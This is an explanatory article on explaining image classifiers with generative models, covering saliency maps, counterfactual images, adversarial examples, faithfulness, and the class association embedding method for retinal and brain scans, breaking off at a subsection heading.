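# Explaining image classifiers with generative models: class-associated codes and their faithfulness

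## What does it mean to explain an image classifier's decision?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. They are commonly used in medicine. Photography of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, is one of the most widely used kinds of imaging in large-scale screening for diseases that threaten sight, according to *FOCUS* (2026), a benchmark of retinal models. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) trained a typical classifier to detect diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina's blood vessels. The classifier was right on 91.0% of test photographs, but its output includes no explanation of its answers.

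Explainable AI tries to give reasons for a model's decisions. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) define an explanation as a presentation of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour in terms a person can understand. An explanation can be local, covering one prediction, such as why the model classified a particular eye as diseased, or global, covering the model as a whole.

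### The classifier as a function

An image classifier might label retinal photographs as normal or diseased. A colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels is a list of 196,608 numbers, three per pixel. The classifier is a function $f$ from that list to a probability for each class. With two classes, the probability of disease is enough, and the classifier labels the photograph "diseased" when that probability exceeds 0.5.

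The target classifier is the trained image classifier whose decisions need explaining. The images for which its output $f(x)$ is exactly 0.5 form the decision boundary, a surface that divides the space of all possible images. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) subtracts 0.5 from the output so that the boundary lies at $f(x)=0$. It treats the boundary as the state of greatest uncertainty and measures each pixel's contribution relative to it. Explaining a decision then means describing what puts an image on one side of the boundary rather than the other.

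### Saliency maps and counterfactual images

A saliency map is a picture that gives each pixel a score for its importance to a decision. One family of methods computes it from gradients, which measure how much an output changes when some quantity inside or at the input of the network changes slightly. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, start from the last convolutional layer of a network, where each filter produces a feature map $A^k$, a grid recording where the filter's pattern occurs and how strongly. They take the gradient of the class score $y^c$ with respect to every cell of that grid and average over the $Z$ cells, which gives the map a weight:

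$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The saliency map is the weighted sum of the feature maps with negative values set to zero, $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k)$. For a diseased eye, it highlights regions that raise the disease score. The method is fast, but in the networks used, the grid had only 14 by 14 cells. When the grid is stretched over a 256-pixel photograph, each cell is about 18 pixels wide, which is larger than the smallest signs of the disease.

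Other methods alter the image and measure how the output changes. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced one of these, LIME, in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It needs no access to the inside of the network. LIME divides the image into superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels), greys out random subsets of them, and runs the classifier on each altered copy. It then fits a simple linear model $g$ that predicts the classifier's output from the list of patches still present, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The coefficients of $g$ are the importance scores. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a classifier labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", no list of patches can explain the label, since the tone covers the whole image. Munroe, da Silva and colleagues (2024) add in *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* that partly greyed images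 are unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change for that reason and not because a patch is missing.

Both kinds of map show a location, but not whether the size, colour or edge of the highlighted spot mattered. A counterfactual image can show this, because it is an image altered so that the target classifier assigns it to a different class. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter et al., 2017) proposed counterfactuals for automated decisions in general. In its example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000. The retinal equivalent is a picture of the same eye without its haemorrhages, which the classifier classifies as normal, and the explanation is the difference between the two pictures.

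### Why a search over pixels finds adversarial examples

The obvious way to make a counterfactual image is to look for the closest picture on the other side of the boundary:

$$\arg\min_{x'} d(x,x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y' \neq y$$

Here $y$ is the original class, $y'$ the desired one and $d$ a measure of distance. Gradient descent can solve this by changing all the pixels in small steps towards the desired class. The result usually looks identical to the original. It is an adversarial example, an input with a tiny, deliberately chosen change that makes a classifier give the wrong answer, often with high confidence. The usual formal definition, which *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reviews, limits the change to a small radius, commonly 8/255 of the brightness range per pixel value.

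Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why such changes exist. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a classifier multiplies each of the 196,608 pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds the products, and converts the total into a probability with the logistic function. A photograph with a total of −3 has a disease probability of about 5%. Suppose every value then shifts by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Each shift is invisible, but each one raises the total, and together they add 196,608 × 0.01 / 255, or about 7.7. The total rises to 4.7 and the disease probability to 99%.

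Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 0.02, which is why ordinary camera noise has little effect. Adding a visible lesion of 20 by 20 pixels, with each of its 1,200 values moved by 0.5 in the most effective direction, would add 6 to the total. That also crosses the boundary, but the new picture is ten times as far from the original in Euclidean distance. A search for the nearest picture therefore finds the invisible change.

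Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are linear enough for the same trick to work, and confirmed it by shifting every pixel according to the sign of its gradient. Finlayson and colleagues applied a repeated version of this attack to their retinal classifier. The imperceptible changes reduced its accuracy from 91.0% to 0%, with an average confidence of 100%. As a control, they pasted in visible patches from the images that the classifier assigned most strongly to the wrong class, which reduced accuracy only to 78.5%.

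Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave strong evidence that the invisible change bears on the classifier's reasons and is not just a malfunction. They perturbed training images imperceptibly so that a standard classifier assigned them to some other class, and relabelled them with that class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. Yet a new network trained on it did well on ordinary, correctly labelled test images. It could only have learned from the invisible patterns, so those patterns must predict the class in real data too. Ilyas and colleagues call them non-robust features because they correlate with the label, but a small perturbation can reverse the correlation.

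Some adversarial examples are nonetheless closer to malfunctions. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) compared an attacked network with others trained the same way from different random starting weights. An attack that also changed the other networks' answers had probably altered a real feature of the data, while one that did not had found a weakness specific to the attacked network. After ordinary random cropping, rotation and colour changes, about 86% of the images built to fool only one network went back to their original label, while about 95% of standard attack images kept the false one.

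If a retinal classifier relies partly on patterns nobody can see, a picture that shows only haemorrhages is an incomplete explanation of its decision. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that making explanations both readable and faithful requires attention to how the model was trained. Adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training set, pushes networks towards visible features. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), standard networks scored at most 0.04% under attack, while adversarially trained ones scored 57% to 74%. On retinal cross-sections that differed from the training data, adversarial training also raised balanced accuracy from 27.72% to 60.90%. But in *VanillaBench* (2026), which covers 186 adversarially trained models, even the ten best scored 6 to 21 percentage points below the best ordinary model on unaltered images. Adversarial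 training also produces a different model, and explaining that model does little to help a clinic understand the classifier it already has.

A different response is to keep the classifier and change what the search may alter. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, observe that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples solve the same optimisation problem, and Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out conditions under which popular methods for the two coincide. Wachter and colleagues had attributed the difference to unsuitable distance measures, which spread a change thinly over many variables, and to adversarial images not being possible real images. Browne and Swift reply that changing a single, visible pixel is often enough to fool a network, and that adversarial images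 still work after being printed and photographed. They argue that the difference is whether the altered variables mean something to people, as income does to a loan applicant, whereas the red value of one pixel means almost nothing to anybody.

### Latent codes and generative models

Generative models, which learn to produce new images resembling their training data, can represent an image with numbers that carry more meaning than its pixel values. In an autoencoder, an encoder network compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called the latent code, and a decoder network rebuilds the image from that code. The two networks are trained together to reproduce the input image. A variational autoencoder (VAE) is also trained to keep its codes close to a bell-shaped distribution. This smooths the space of codes, so a point between the codes of two training images usually decodes to a sensible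 image.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) has a generator, which turns codes into images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell those images from real ones. At the same time, the generator learns to make images that the discriminator classifies as real. GANs tend to produce more natural pictures than simple autoencoders, but many have no encoder, so finding the code for an existing photograph takes extra work. A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it in many small steps. The starting noise is normally as large as the image, so the model does not compress the image, although some variants run the process on a short code.

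Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, show what a code changes. They encode an image as $z$ and repeat the update

$$z \leftarrow z + \eta\,\nabla_z f(G(z))$$

where $G$ is the decoder and $\eta$ the step size, until the classifier's output reaches the target. This is the same kind of gradient search that produces adversarial noise, but it can only move between images that the decoder is able to draw. On handwritten digits, with a VAE that used 64 numbers per image, a 4 became a 9 as its left prong curled and lengthened. Class association embedding goes a step further and splits the latent code into a part for what decides the class and a part for everything else.

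The drawback of this restriction is that the explanation cannot show anything the decoder cannot reproduce. A decoder rebuilds images only approximately and tends to lose fine, low-contrast patterns, which may include the non-robust features that the classifier relies on.

### Faithfulness and its three strengths

A good decoder trained on retinal photographs will produce convincing retinal images whatever the target classifier has learned. We should therefore distinguish plausibility (how reasonable an explanation looks to people) from faithfulness (how well it reflects what the classifier uses). Nauta and colleagues found that one in three papers introducing an explanation method supported it only with hand-picked examples, which can at best show plausibility. An odd-looking explanation is also ambiguous, because either the classifier or the explainer may be at fault.

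Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a cat and a dog until the network classified it as an airliner with more than 99.99% confidence. Grad-CAM maps for "cat" and "dog" still highlighted the right animals. The researchers present this as robustness, which it is for locating animals. But the maps look reasonable without explaining why the network classified the image as an airliner. Randomisation tests check for a related failure by scrambling a network's weights and seeing whether its explanations change.

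Claims of faithfulness also differ in strength. The weakest claim is that an explanation agrees with the classifier's outputs. A counterfactual image meets this standard if the target classifier assigns it to the new class, and LIME's linear model meets it if its predictions match the classifier's on the greyed-out copies. We can check this just by running the classifier. But agreement alone is little evidence of why the classifier made its decision, because almost any competent classifier will label a picture of a typical healthy retina "normal", whichever features it relies on.

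A stronger claim is that the explanation identifies the input features that cause those outputs. Suppose most of the diseased photographs in a training set came from one clinic whose camera leaves a dark rim. The rim is then a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. A generative model trained on the same photographs may learn that haemorrhages and dark rims occur together and remove both at once. If the classifier's answer then flips, one has to alter the rim and the haemorrhages separately to tell which change caused it.

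Selvaraju and colleagues ran a rough test of this kind by masking patches of an image and measuring how much the class score changed. The rank correlation between those changes and Grad-CAM's scores was 0.254, better than the 0.168 of an older gradient method but still low. Their more persuasive evidence came from a classifier of doctors and nurses. Grad-CAM's maps highlighted faces and hair, and in the training pictures 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. When they added female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on more balanced test pictures rose from 82% to 90%. This is also a small example of local explanations combining to form a global one.

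The strongest claim for an explanation is that it corresponds to the classifier's internal computation, the steps by which the network turns pixels into a probability. Two networks can give the same output for every possible image but compute it differently, and an explanation based only on inputs and outputs cannot distinguish them. A full printout of a network's weights would be perfectly faithful but unreadable, so completeness alone is not enough. Grad-CAM uses feature maps and gradients from inside the network but reduces them to a single coarse grid. The latent code of a separately trained generative model plays no part in the target classifier's computation, so even a code that flips every decision correctly would need further evidence to count as a description of how the classifier works.

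## How does class association embedding encode and explain a decision?

Class association embedding splits an image's latent code in two. A team at the Shenzhen Institute of Advanced Technology developed the method, and Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe it in full in *Accurate Explanation Model for Image Classifiers using Class Association Embedding*. They applied it to retinal cross-sections, two collections of brain scans, chest X-rays and photographs of faces. For each collection, they also trained a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network, as the target classifier.

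The retinal images come from optical coherence tomography (OCT), which shows the retina's layers in cross-section. They fall into four classes: normal, drusen (small deposits under the retina), diabetic macular oedema (swelling from leaking vessels) and choroidal neovascularisation (CNV, abnormal vessels growing up from the tissue below the retina). The training set has 8,000 images of each class.

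### The two codes

The encoder has two modules, $E_c$ and $E_s$. Given an image $x$, $E_c$ produces the class-associated code, $c = E_c(x)$, a set of 8 numbers that should hold the features that decide the class. $E_s$ produces the individual code, $s = E_s(x)$, which should hold everything about the image that does not bear on its class. The individual code consists of 256 grids of 64 by 64 cells, or 1,048,576 numbers, compared with 196,608 in the image itself.

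The individual code therefore doesn't compress the image. It is large enough to hold the whole image five times over, including every sign of disease, so only the training procedure can keep class information out of it. The class-associated code is a bottleneck because it has only eight numbers. These can record that an eye has a large pocket of fluid, but hardly the outline of the retina around it, so the decoder probably has to use the individual code to place the fluid.

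The decoder $G$ takes one code of each kind and generates an image, $G(c,s)$. A discriminator with two output heads then scores the image. As in any GAN, the realism head $D_r$ gives the probability that the image is real rather than generated, which here means a real scan. The class head $D_c$ gives a probability for each class.

The origin of the class head affects what the codes can explain. Xie and colleagues describe the method as needing only images and their classes, without access to the target classifier's internals, and the discriminator normally learns its class head from those classes. They add that the target classifier can replace the class head, in which case its outputs shape the codes. If a separate class head is trained on the data set's own labels, the target classifier doesn't influence the codes and is used only afterwards, when someone derives an explanation from them.

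Class association embedding is a variant of the cycle-GAN, a model that translates images of one kind into another and back. It uses the same encoder and decoder for every class, whereas most cycle-GANs treat the two directions differently. This puts the codes of normal and diseased eyes in the same space, so one can compare them.

### One pair of images through the network

Suppose training draws a scan $x_A$ that shows CNV and a normal scan $x_B$ of another eye.

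1. The encoder turns the scans into the codes $(c_A, s_A)$ and $(c_B, s_B)$.
2. The scans exchange class-associated codes, a step called a class swap. The decoder draws $x'_A = G(c_B, s_A)$, which should show the first eye without its abnormal vessels, and $x'_B = G(c_A, s_B)$, which should show the second eye with them.
3. The encoder processes the new images. From $x'_A$ it should recover the codes that went in, $c_B$ and $s_A$, and from $x'_B$ it should recover $c_A$ and $s_B$.
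4. The decoder combines each recovered individual code with the class-associated code that its scan started with. If $s'_A$ is the individual code recovered from $x'_A$, then $G(c_A, s'_A)$ should reproduce $x_A$.

Swapping the codes back is necessary because nobody has a scan of the same eye at the same moment with and without the disease, so there is no real scan to compare with the swapped image $x'_A$ pixel by pixel. Swapping back should reproduce the original scan, so the final image can be compared with that.

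Normal and CNV scans alone form 64 million possible pairs, so pairs are drawn at random during training. With four classes, each pair still comes from two different ones.

### The loss terms

Six terms measure how far the encoder and decoder fall short of these aims.

| Term | Formula | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Image reconstruction | $\lVert G(c_A,s_A)-x_A\rVert_1$ | 10 |
| Class-code reconstruction | $\lVert E_c(G(c_A,s_B))-c_A\rVert_1$ | 1 |
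| Individual-code reconstruction | $\lVert E_s(G(c_B,s_A))-s_A\rVert_1$ | 1 |
| Cycle | $\lVert G(c_A,E_s(G(c_B,s_A)))-x_A\rVert_1$ | 10 |
| Adversarial | $-\log D_r(G(c_B,s_A))$ | 1 |
| Classification | $-\log D_c^{\,y_B}(G(c_B,s_A))$ | 1 |

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of absolute differences, and $D_c^{\,y_B}$ is the probability that the class head assigns to $y_B$, the class of the second scan. Each term is repeated with A and B exchanged. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to lower the weighted total, averaged over many pairs.

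The image reconstruction term penalizes errors in encoding and decoding an image without a swap. The two code terms penalize errors in step 3, and the cycle term penalizes errors in step 4. The last two terms are low when a swapped image looks real and belongs to its new class. For example, the classification term is 0.11 if the class head gives the intended class a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the probability is 0.1. Xie and colleagues gave the two image terms ten times the weight of the others because the explanation compares two images, and any error in generating them would appear as a false difference.

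The discriminator has its own loss, which trains it to tell real scans from swapped ones (weight 1) and to classify real scans correctly (weight 2). Excluding swapped scans from the classification term is sensible, because a swapped scan may still show its old class, and the class head would then learn from a wrong label.

The code terms are also meant to make the code space smooth, so that nearby codes give similar images. Many cycle-GANs compare only the images, or the images and the class codes. Xie and colleagues argue that if the individual codes aren't constrained too, they drift and cause the class-associated codes to drift with them. They support this by comparing their method with ICAM-reg, an earlier generative explainer that has a similar class-code term but no individual-code term. ICAM-reg's codes formed a bell-shaped cloud with little visible structure. But ICAM-reg differs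 in other ways too, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the individual-code term.

### Why class features should move into the short code

If the encoder were trained only to reconstruct images, it could split the signs of disease between the two codes in any way. Xie and colleagues argue that this does not happen because the features of a class tend to occur together, and an image with only some of them looks wrong. They call this argument building-block coherency.

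Suppose the class-associated code records the fluid in a CNV scan, but the individual code still records that the layers above the fluid bulge upwards. If the scan swaps class-associated codes with a normal scan, the decoder produces a retina whose layers bulge with no fluid beneath them. Real scans rarely look like this, so the realism head gives the image a low score, and the class head may not confidently classify it as normal. Both discriminator terms rise. Over many pairs, training can lower them by removing the bulge from the individual code. But if neither code records the bulge, the decoder cannot reproduce the original scan, and the heavily weighted image terms rise. Training can lower all of these terms only by moving the bulge into the class-associated code, along with the fluid.

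There is no such penalty for a useless feature in the class-associated code. The method relies instead on the code's limit of eight numbers, which leaves little room for anything that does not help with the swaps. Earlier "disentangling" methods generate a set of latent features and flip them one at a time to see which ones change the class. Xie and colleagues think this overlooks interactions between features and often produces a long list of them.

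The argument is weaker for features that occur independently of the others. If a faint texture is somewhat more common in diseased eyes but also appears in many healthy ones, a swapped image that keeps it still looks real, and neither head is likely to score it much lower. The decoder could also learn to leave out signs of disease whenever it receives a normal class-associated code, even though the individual code still contains them. The individual-code term discourages this, because the encoder could not then recover those signs from the swapped image, but some leakage (class information that remains in the individual code) is still possible.

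The argument also applies to accidental features. In the earlier example of the camera's dark rim, an image with the rim but no haemorrhages would look as unreal as one with a bulge but no fluid, so the rim should move into the class-associated code too. The explanation will then alter the rim, as it needs to if the classifier relies on it, but it will do so even if the classifier ignores the rim.

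Class-associated codes transfer between images. After class swaps, the target classifier gave the intended answer for at least 88.8% of test images in every collection. Xie and colleagues also combined the class-associated code of one retinal scan with the individual codes of seven others. The resulting images showed similar lesions in seven differently shaped retinas, and other starting scans gave the same pattern. The class-associated code therefore describes something that different eyes can share.

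### Reading off an explanation

To explain the classification of a new scan, one encodes it and picks a reference image from the class to compare it with. A transition path then leads from the scan's class-associated code $c_A$ to the reference's code $c_R$. In the 2024 paper it is a straight line,

$$c(t) = (1-t)\,c_A + t\,c_R, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1,$$

while the individual code $s_A$ stays fixed. The decoder draws a frame $x_n = G(c(t_n), s_A)$ at each of several points along the path. The target classifier scores each frame, and the series can stop at the first one that it assigns to the other class. That frame is the counterfactual image. Going further would make the image more typical of the new class but would add changes that the flip did not require.

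The frames also yield a saliency map. If $p_n$ is the classifier's probability for the original class at frame $n$, the score of each pixel is

$$S = \sum_n (p_{n-1}-p_n)\,\lvert x_n - x_{n-1}\rvert .$$

Each difference between neighbouring frames thus counts in proportion to how much the classifier's output moved in that step.

All the numbers in the following example are invented, and the class-associated code has two numbers instead of eight. A scan with CNV has the code (2, 1), and a normal reference has the code (−2, 3). The last three columns give the brightness of single pixels, on a scale from 0 to 255.

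| $t$ | Code | Probability of CNV | Lesion pixel | Layer-edge pixel | Background pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | 0.96 | 200 | 120 | 40 |
| 0.25 | (1, 1.5) | 0.90 | 190 | 118 | 46 |
| 0.50 | (0, 2) | 0.62 | 150 | 116 | 47 |
| 0.75 | (−1, 2.5) | 0.18 | 90 | 112 | 47 |

The class flips at $t = 0.75$, so the series stops there. The probability fell by 0.06, 0.28 and 0.44 in the three steps. Weighting the pixel changes in each step by these falls gives the lesion pixel a score of 0.06 × 10 + 0.28 × 40 + 0.44 × 60 = 38.2, the layer edge 2.4 and the background 0.6. Subtracting the last frame from the first would have given 110, 8 and 7, leaving the layer edge and the background almost equal. The weights separate them because the background changed mostly in the first step, when the probability hardly fell.

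However, the weights only show which pixels changed at the same time as the probability. If a dark rim fades in the same steps as the lesion, the rim gets credit in proportion to its own change, whether or not the classifier uses it.

Xie and colleagues allow two shortcuts. The first is to decode the reference's code directly, without a path. The second, for a straight path, is to subtract the final image from the original. This second shortcut omits the weighting, and it also adds the decoder's reconstruction errors to the map if the subtraction starts from the original scan rather than its reconstruction.

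With more than two classes, each alternative class needs its own path and gives its own map. A path from CNV to normal shows why the scan looks diseased, while a path from CNV to drusen shows what separates those two diseases, which may lie in another part of the image.

### The map of all the codes

Encoding every image in a data set gives a set of points in eight dimensions. Xie and colleagues mapped these points onto two dimensions with t-SNE, a technique designed to keep neighbouring points together. The four retinal classes formed separate groups, arranged in much the same way for the training and test images. The map serves as the method's global explanation. A user can take an image of a single eye as a template, follow different paths across the map, and see which lesions appear.

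On the map, the drusen cases lay beside the path from normal to CNV. This agrees with medical knowledge, since eyes with drusen can develop CNV. The method recovered this relation even though the training data contained no information about the order of the diseases.

A t-SNE map is a poor basis for claims about paths because it can bend straight lines and distort large distances. The first version of the method used principal component analysis, a linear projection that keeps straight lines straight, and the drusen cases appeared near the same path. The arrangement is therefore probably not just a product of t-SNE, but it may reflect only how the scans look. Small deposits alter a retina less than new vessels do, so drusen scans should look intermediate whether or not one condition leads to the other. Since the scans themselves could produce this arrangement, it is better evidence about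 the data than about the target classifier.

### The local-trap argument

Xie and colleagues argue that the map, besides giving an overview, helps avoid the "local traps" that catch methods without one. A classifier's probability, plotted over the space of images, has many peaks and valleys. Methods based on gradients or on single perturbations follow the steepest slope from the starting image, which may point away from the nearest place where the class flips. Methods that make many small changes in succession can end up in a hollow where no further small change helps. A third group searches for a combination of features that carries the image across the class boundary. Without the map, these methods may cross the boundary far from the nearest point and make many unnecessary changes, which then appear in the explanation as if they mattered.

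One example is a retinal scan with a lesion at the middle right. The patch-masking method LIME also highlighted an area at the top right, outside the retina. Masking this area lowered the probability of disease but didn't flip the class. Masking the lesion did flip the class, and masking both areas lowered the probability about as much as masking the lesion alone. A method that uses every change that lowers the probability will include the area outside the retina, while a short path to the other class should leave it out.

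Whether LIME made a mistake here is debatable. The outer area is not a sign of disease, but masking it did change the classifier's output, and perhaps a faithful explanation should report that. The example does not show whether the output changed because the classifier uses that area or because of the masking itself, which is the problem Munroe and colleagues raised.

Class association embedding avoids such traps because it does not search step by step. It moves the image's code in a straight line toward the code of a real image of the other class, so it cannot get stuck in a local minimum along the way. However, the result depends on which reference image is chosen. Xie and colleagues describe the path as nearly the shortest one that flips the class, but a straight line is only the shortest path in code space to the chosen reference. Another reference might flip the class sooner and change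 the image differently.

### Do straight lines leave the data?

The decoder has learned to generate images only from codes like those of real scans. A straight line between two groups of codes may cross an empty region. Images generated from that region may not look like any real retina, and the classifier's outputs for them would reveal little about how it classifies real patients' scans.

Pegios, Feragen and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal*, demonstrate the problem with points on a curved sheet that has a hole in the middle. They trained a VAE on the points and ran ordinary gradient descent in its latent space. The search went straight across the hole, because neither the classifier nor the flat geometry of the latent space marked it as empty. Their remedy comes from Riemannian geometry, the mathematics of curved spaces, in which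 the length of a step depends on where it starts and which way it goes. At a latent code $z$, a matrix defines this length:

$$M(z) = J_\mu(z)^\top J_\mu(z) + J_\sigma(z)^\top J_\sigma(z)$$

$J_\mu$ lists how fast each output of the decoder changes with each number in the code, so a step that changes the output a lot counts as long. $J_\sigma$ does the same for the decoder's uncertainty, which the design forces to grow away from the training codes. Steps into empty regions therefore become very long. The search then uses the update

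$$z \leftarrow z - \eta\,\frac{r}{\lVert r\rVert_2}, \qquad r = M(z)^{-1}\,\nabla_z\,\ell,$$

where $\ell$ is the classification loss and $\eta$ the step size. Multiplying by $M^{-1}$ turns the search away from costly directions. In the example, it went around the hole.

Pegios and colleagues also tested the method on tables of personal data. For census records, with a classifier that predicts income, it reduced the average distance from a counterfactual to the nearest real record after 100 steps from 0.33 to 0.06, while the share of successful counterfactuals fell only from 99% to 96%. After 50 steps, the share was 70% with the method and 99% without it, so staying closer to real records takes more steps. They warn that the available methods for estimating a decoder's uncertainty work only in low-dimensional spaces. A class-associated code has just eight dimensions, which should make the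 geometry manageable, but the standard decoder gives no estimate of uncertainty, and the matrix would differ for each individual code.

*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with GANs that generate animals, faces and leaves. Images along a straight line between two latent codes showed warped shapes and animals of no clear species. The method of Pegios and colleagues often ended in an adversarial image. Zaher and colleagues say this is because the method measures distance by pixels or by the features of an ordinary classifier, and small invisible changes can distort both.

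They measure distance by the features of an adversarially trained network instead. A path consists of latent codes $z_0, \dots, z_T$, and the method minimises

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i}\sum_{k} \frac{w_k}{\delta t}\,\bigl\lVert h_k(g(z_{i+1})) - h_k(g(z_i))\bigr\rVert_2^2,$$

where $g$ is the generator, $h_k$ the output of the robust network's layer $k$, $w_k$ a weight that evens out the sizes of the layers, and $\delta t = 1/T$. The path begins as a line to a real example of the target class. The method first smooths the points in between, then releases the endpoint and draws it back towards the original image while keeping it in the new class. This use of a real example as a guide resembles the reference image in class association embedding, and Zaher and colleagues give a similar reason for it: local gradient steps miss the overall structure of the space.

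On the animal pictures, all five methods flipped the classifier's decision in 92% to 98% of cases. On a score for whether the results lay among real images of the target class, the new method reached 0.74, and none of the others exceeded 0.05. The score depends on robust features, which the new method optimises, so the comparison favours it to some extent. The new method's explanations are also not fully faithful to ordinary classifiers, which rely partly on the fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described. A path that avoids those patterns does not explain that part of the decision.

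*The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models* (2017) found that the image spaces learned by VAEs had surprisingly little curvature, so straight lines in latent space ran close to the shortest paths. Its experiments covered only VAEs trained on faces and house numbers. Xie and colleagues tested in two ways whether the result extends to class-associated codes.

They first generated 2,000 new codes for each retinal class by mixing the codes of existing test images, and decoded all of them with a single individual code. The target classifier assigned the images to the intended class 93.44% of the time for normal, 94.11% for diabetic macular oedema, 97.20% for CNV and 97.58% for drusen. Codes that lie between known codes of the same class therefore mostly decode to that class. But the test provides little evidence about the space between classes, which a transition path has to cross. It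 also relied on the classifier's output, and a classifier may assign the expected class to an image that looks wrong.

The second test did cross between classes, following a random straight line from one to another. Along the line, the classifier's probability changed continuously and in only one direction. The continuity is expected because the decoder and the classifier are both continuous functions. The steady direction is more informative, since the probability might well rise and fall along a path through meaningless images, but it does not show that the images along the line look like real scans.

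Stronger evidence against straight lines comes from the same research group. In *A Weakly Supervised and Globally Explainable Learning Framework for Brain Tumor Segmentation*, Xie, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used class association embedding to outline tumours by comparing each scan with a tumour-free version of itself. They replaced the straight line with a route through a graph. To build the graph, they reduced the 8-number codes with t-SNE, divided the reduced space into overlapping regions and clustered the codes within each region. Each cluster became a node, and they linked any two nodes that shared images. Dijkstra's algorithm then found the shortest route from the scan's node to a randomly chosen node of the opposite class. The decoder used the average code of each node along the route until the classifier's prediction flipped.

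The following table gives the average overlap between the predicted and true tumour outlines on two public data sets, measured by intersection over union, which is 1 for a perfect match.

| Codes used for the comparison image | BraTS2020 | BraTS2021 |
|---|---|---|
| The reference image's own code, no path | 0.4050 | 0.5160 |
| Points on a straight line | 0.4516 | 0.5372 |
| Nodes on the shortest route through the graph | 0.6373 | 0.5791 |

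The graph worked better than the straight line, which worked better than no path. Part of the graph's advantage over the line may come from averaging, since a node's code combines many images while the line connects the codes of only two. The advantage was much smaller on BraTS2021, which had about five times as many training images, perhaps because more data leave fewer gaps for a line to cross. The overlap measures how well the method finds tumours, but the classifier may not have relied on them.

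### From the 2023 paper to its successors

The method first appeared in *Active Globally Explainable Learning for Medical Images via Class Association Embedding* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2023). That version already had the weighted difference maps, the rule of stopping at the first flip, and the smoothness test, which gave the same results. It described the training as random shuffling of pairs, and the 2024 paper added the building-block argument for why the shuffling should separate the codes. The first version covered only OCT scans and PALM, a collection of photographs for detecting eye damage from severe short-sightedness. The 2024 paper dropped PALM and added the brain scans and chest X-rays, as well as the faces, which extended the method beyond medicine.

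A successor method, class-association manifold learning, later appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*. *Bridging the interpretability gap for medical artificial intelligence models* (2026) describes how the method includes a topology map, and users explore the classifier's decision rules by moving across the map and generating contrasting examples. SIAT's announcement, *Efficient Algorithm Enables Translation of Black-box AI Models* (2026), reports that the method also covers heart recordings and gene activity, and that using only eight dimensions lowers accuracy by about 1% to 3%.

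Claims about how well the codes capture the classifier's behaviour became stronger over the same period. In 2023, Xie and colleagues listed as a limitation that they did not know whether the codes fully represented the model's behaviour. The 2024 paper concluded that the codes emulate the classifier with high precision, and by 2026 SIAT was describing them as governing nearly all of a model's behaviour.

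## How do other generative models tie a code to a classifier?

Class association embedding usually learns its codes from the data set's labels and uses the target classifier only when generating an explanation from those codes. Two classifiers trained on the same retinal photographs would therefore get the same codes, even if one relied on haemorrhages and the other on the dark camera rim. Other generative explainers use the classifier at different stages. Generative causal explanations and StylEx include its outputs in the training loss. ICAM combines the classifier and the generative model in one network, while ABELE and DiffEx query the classifier only after the generative model is complete.

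### Generative causal explanations

O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, split the latent code of a VAE into two short lists of numbers. Changing the $K$ causal factors $\alpha$ should change the classifier's output. The $L$ factors $\beta$ help make the image realistic but should not affect the output. Roughly, $\alpha$ corresponds to the class-associated code and $\beta$ to the individual code. The decoder $g$ turns both lists into an image, $g(\alpha,\beta)$.

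A causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, shows how these parts relate. Arrows lead from $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the image $X$, and from $X$ to the classifier's output $Y$. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues base the graph on three principles. It should describe how the quantities produce one another, not just how they correlate. It should contain a path from the image to the output, because a classifier computes its output from the image. The explanation should be derived from the classifier's output, not from the true classes.

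This last principle distinguishes the method from most related methods. Neither the graph nor the training objective includes the true labels. If the classifier labels a healthy eye "diseased" because of a dark rim, the method treats that answer as something to explain rather than an error. The two classifiers in the example above could therefore get different codes, provided they disagree on some of the images the decoder generates.

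#### Information flow

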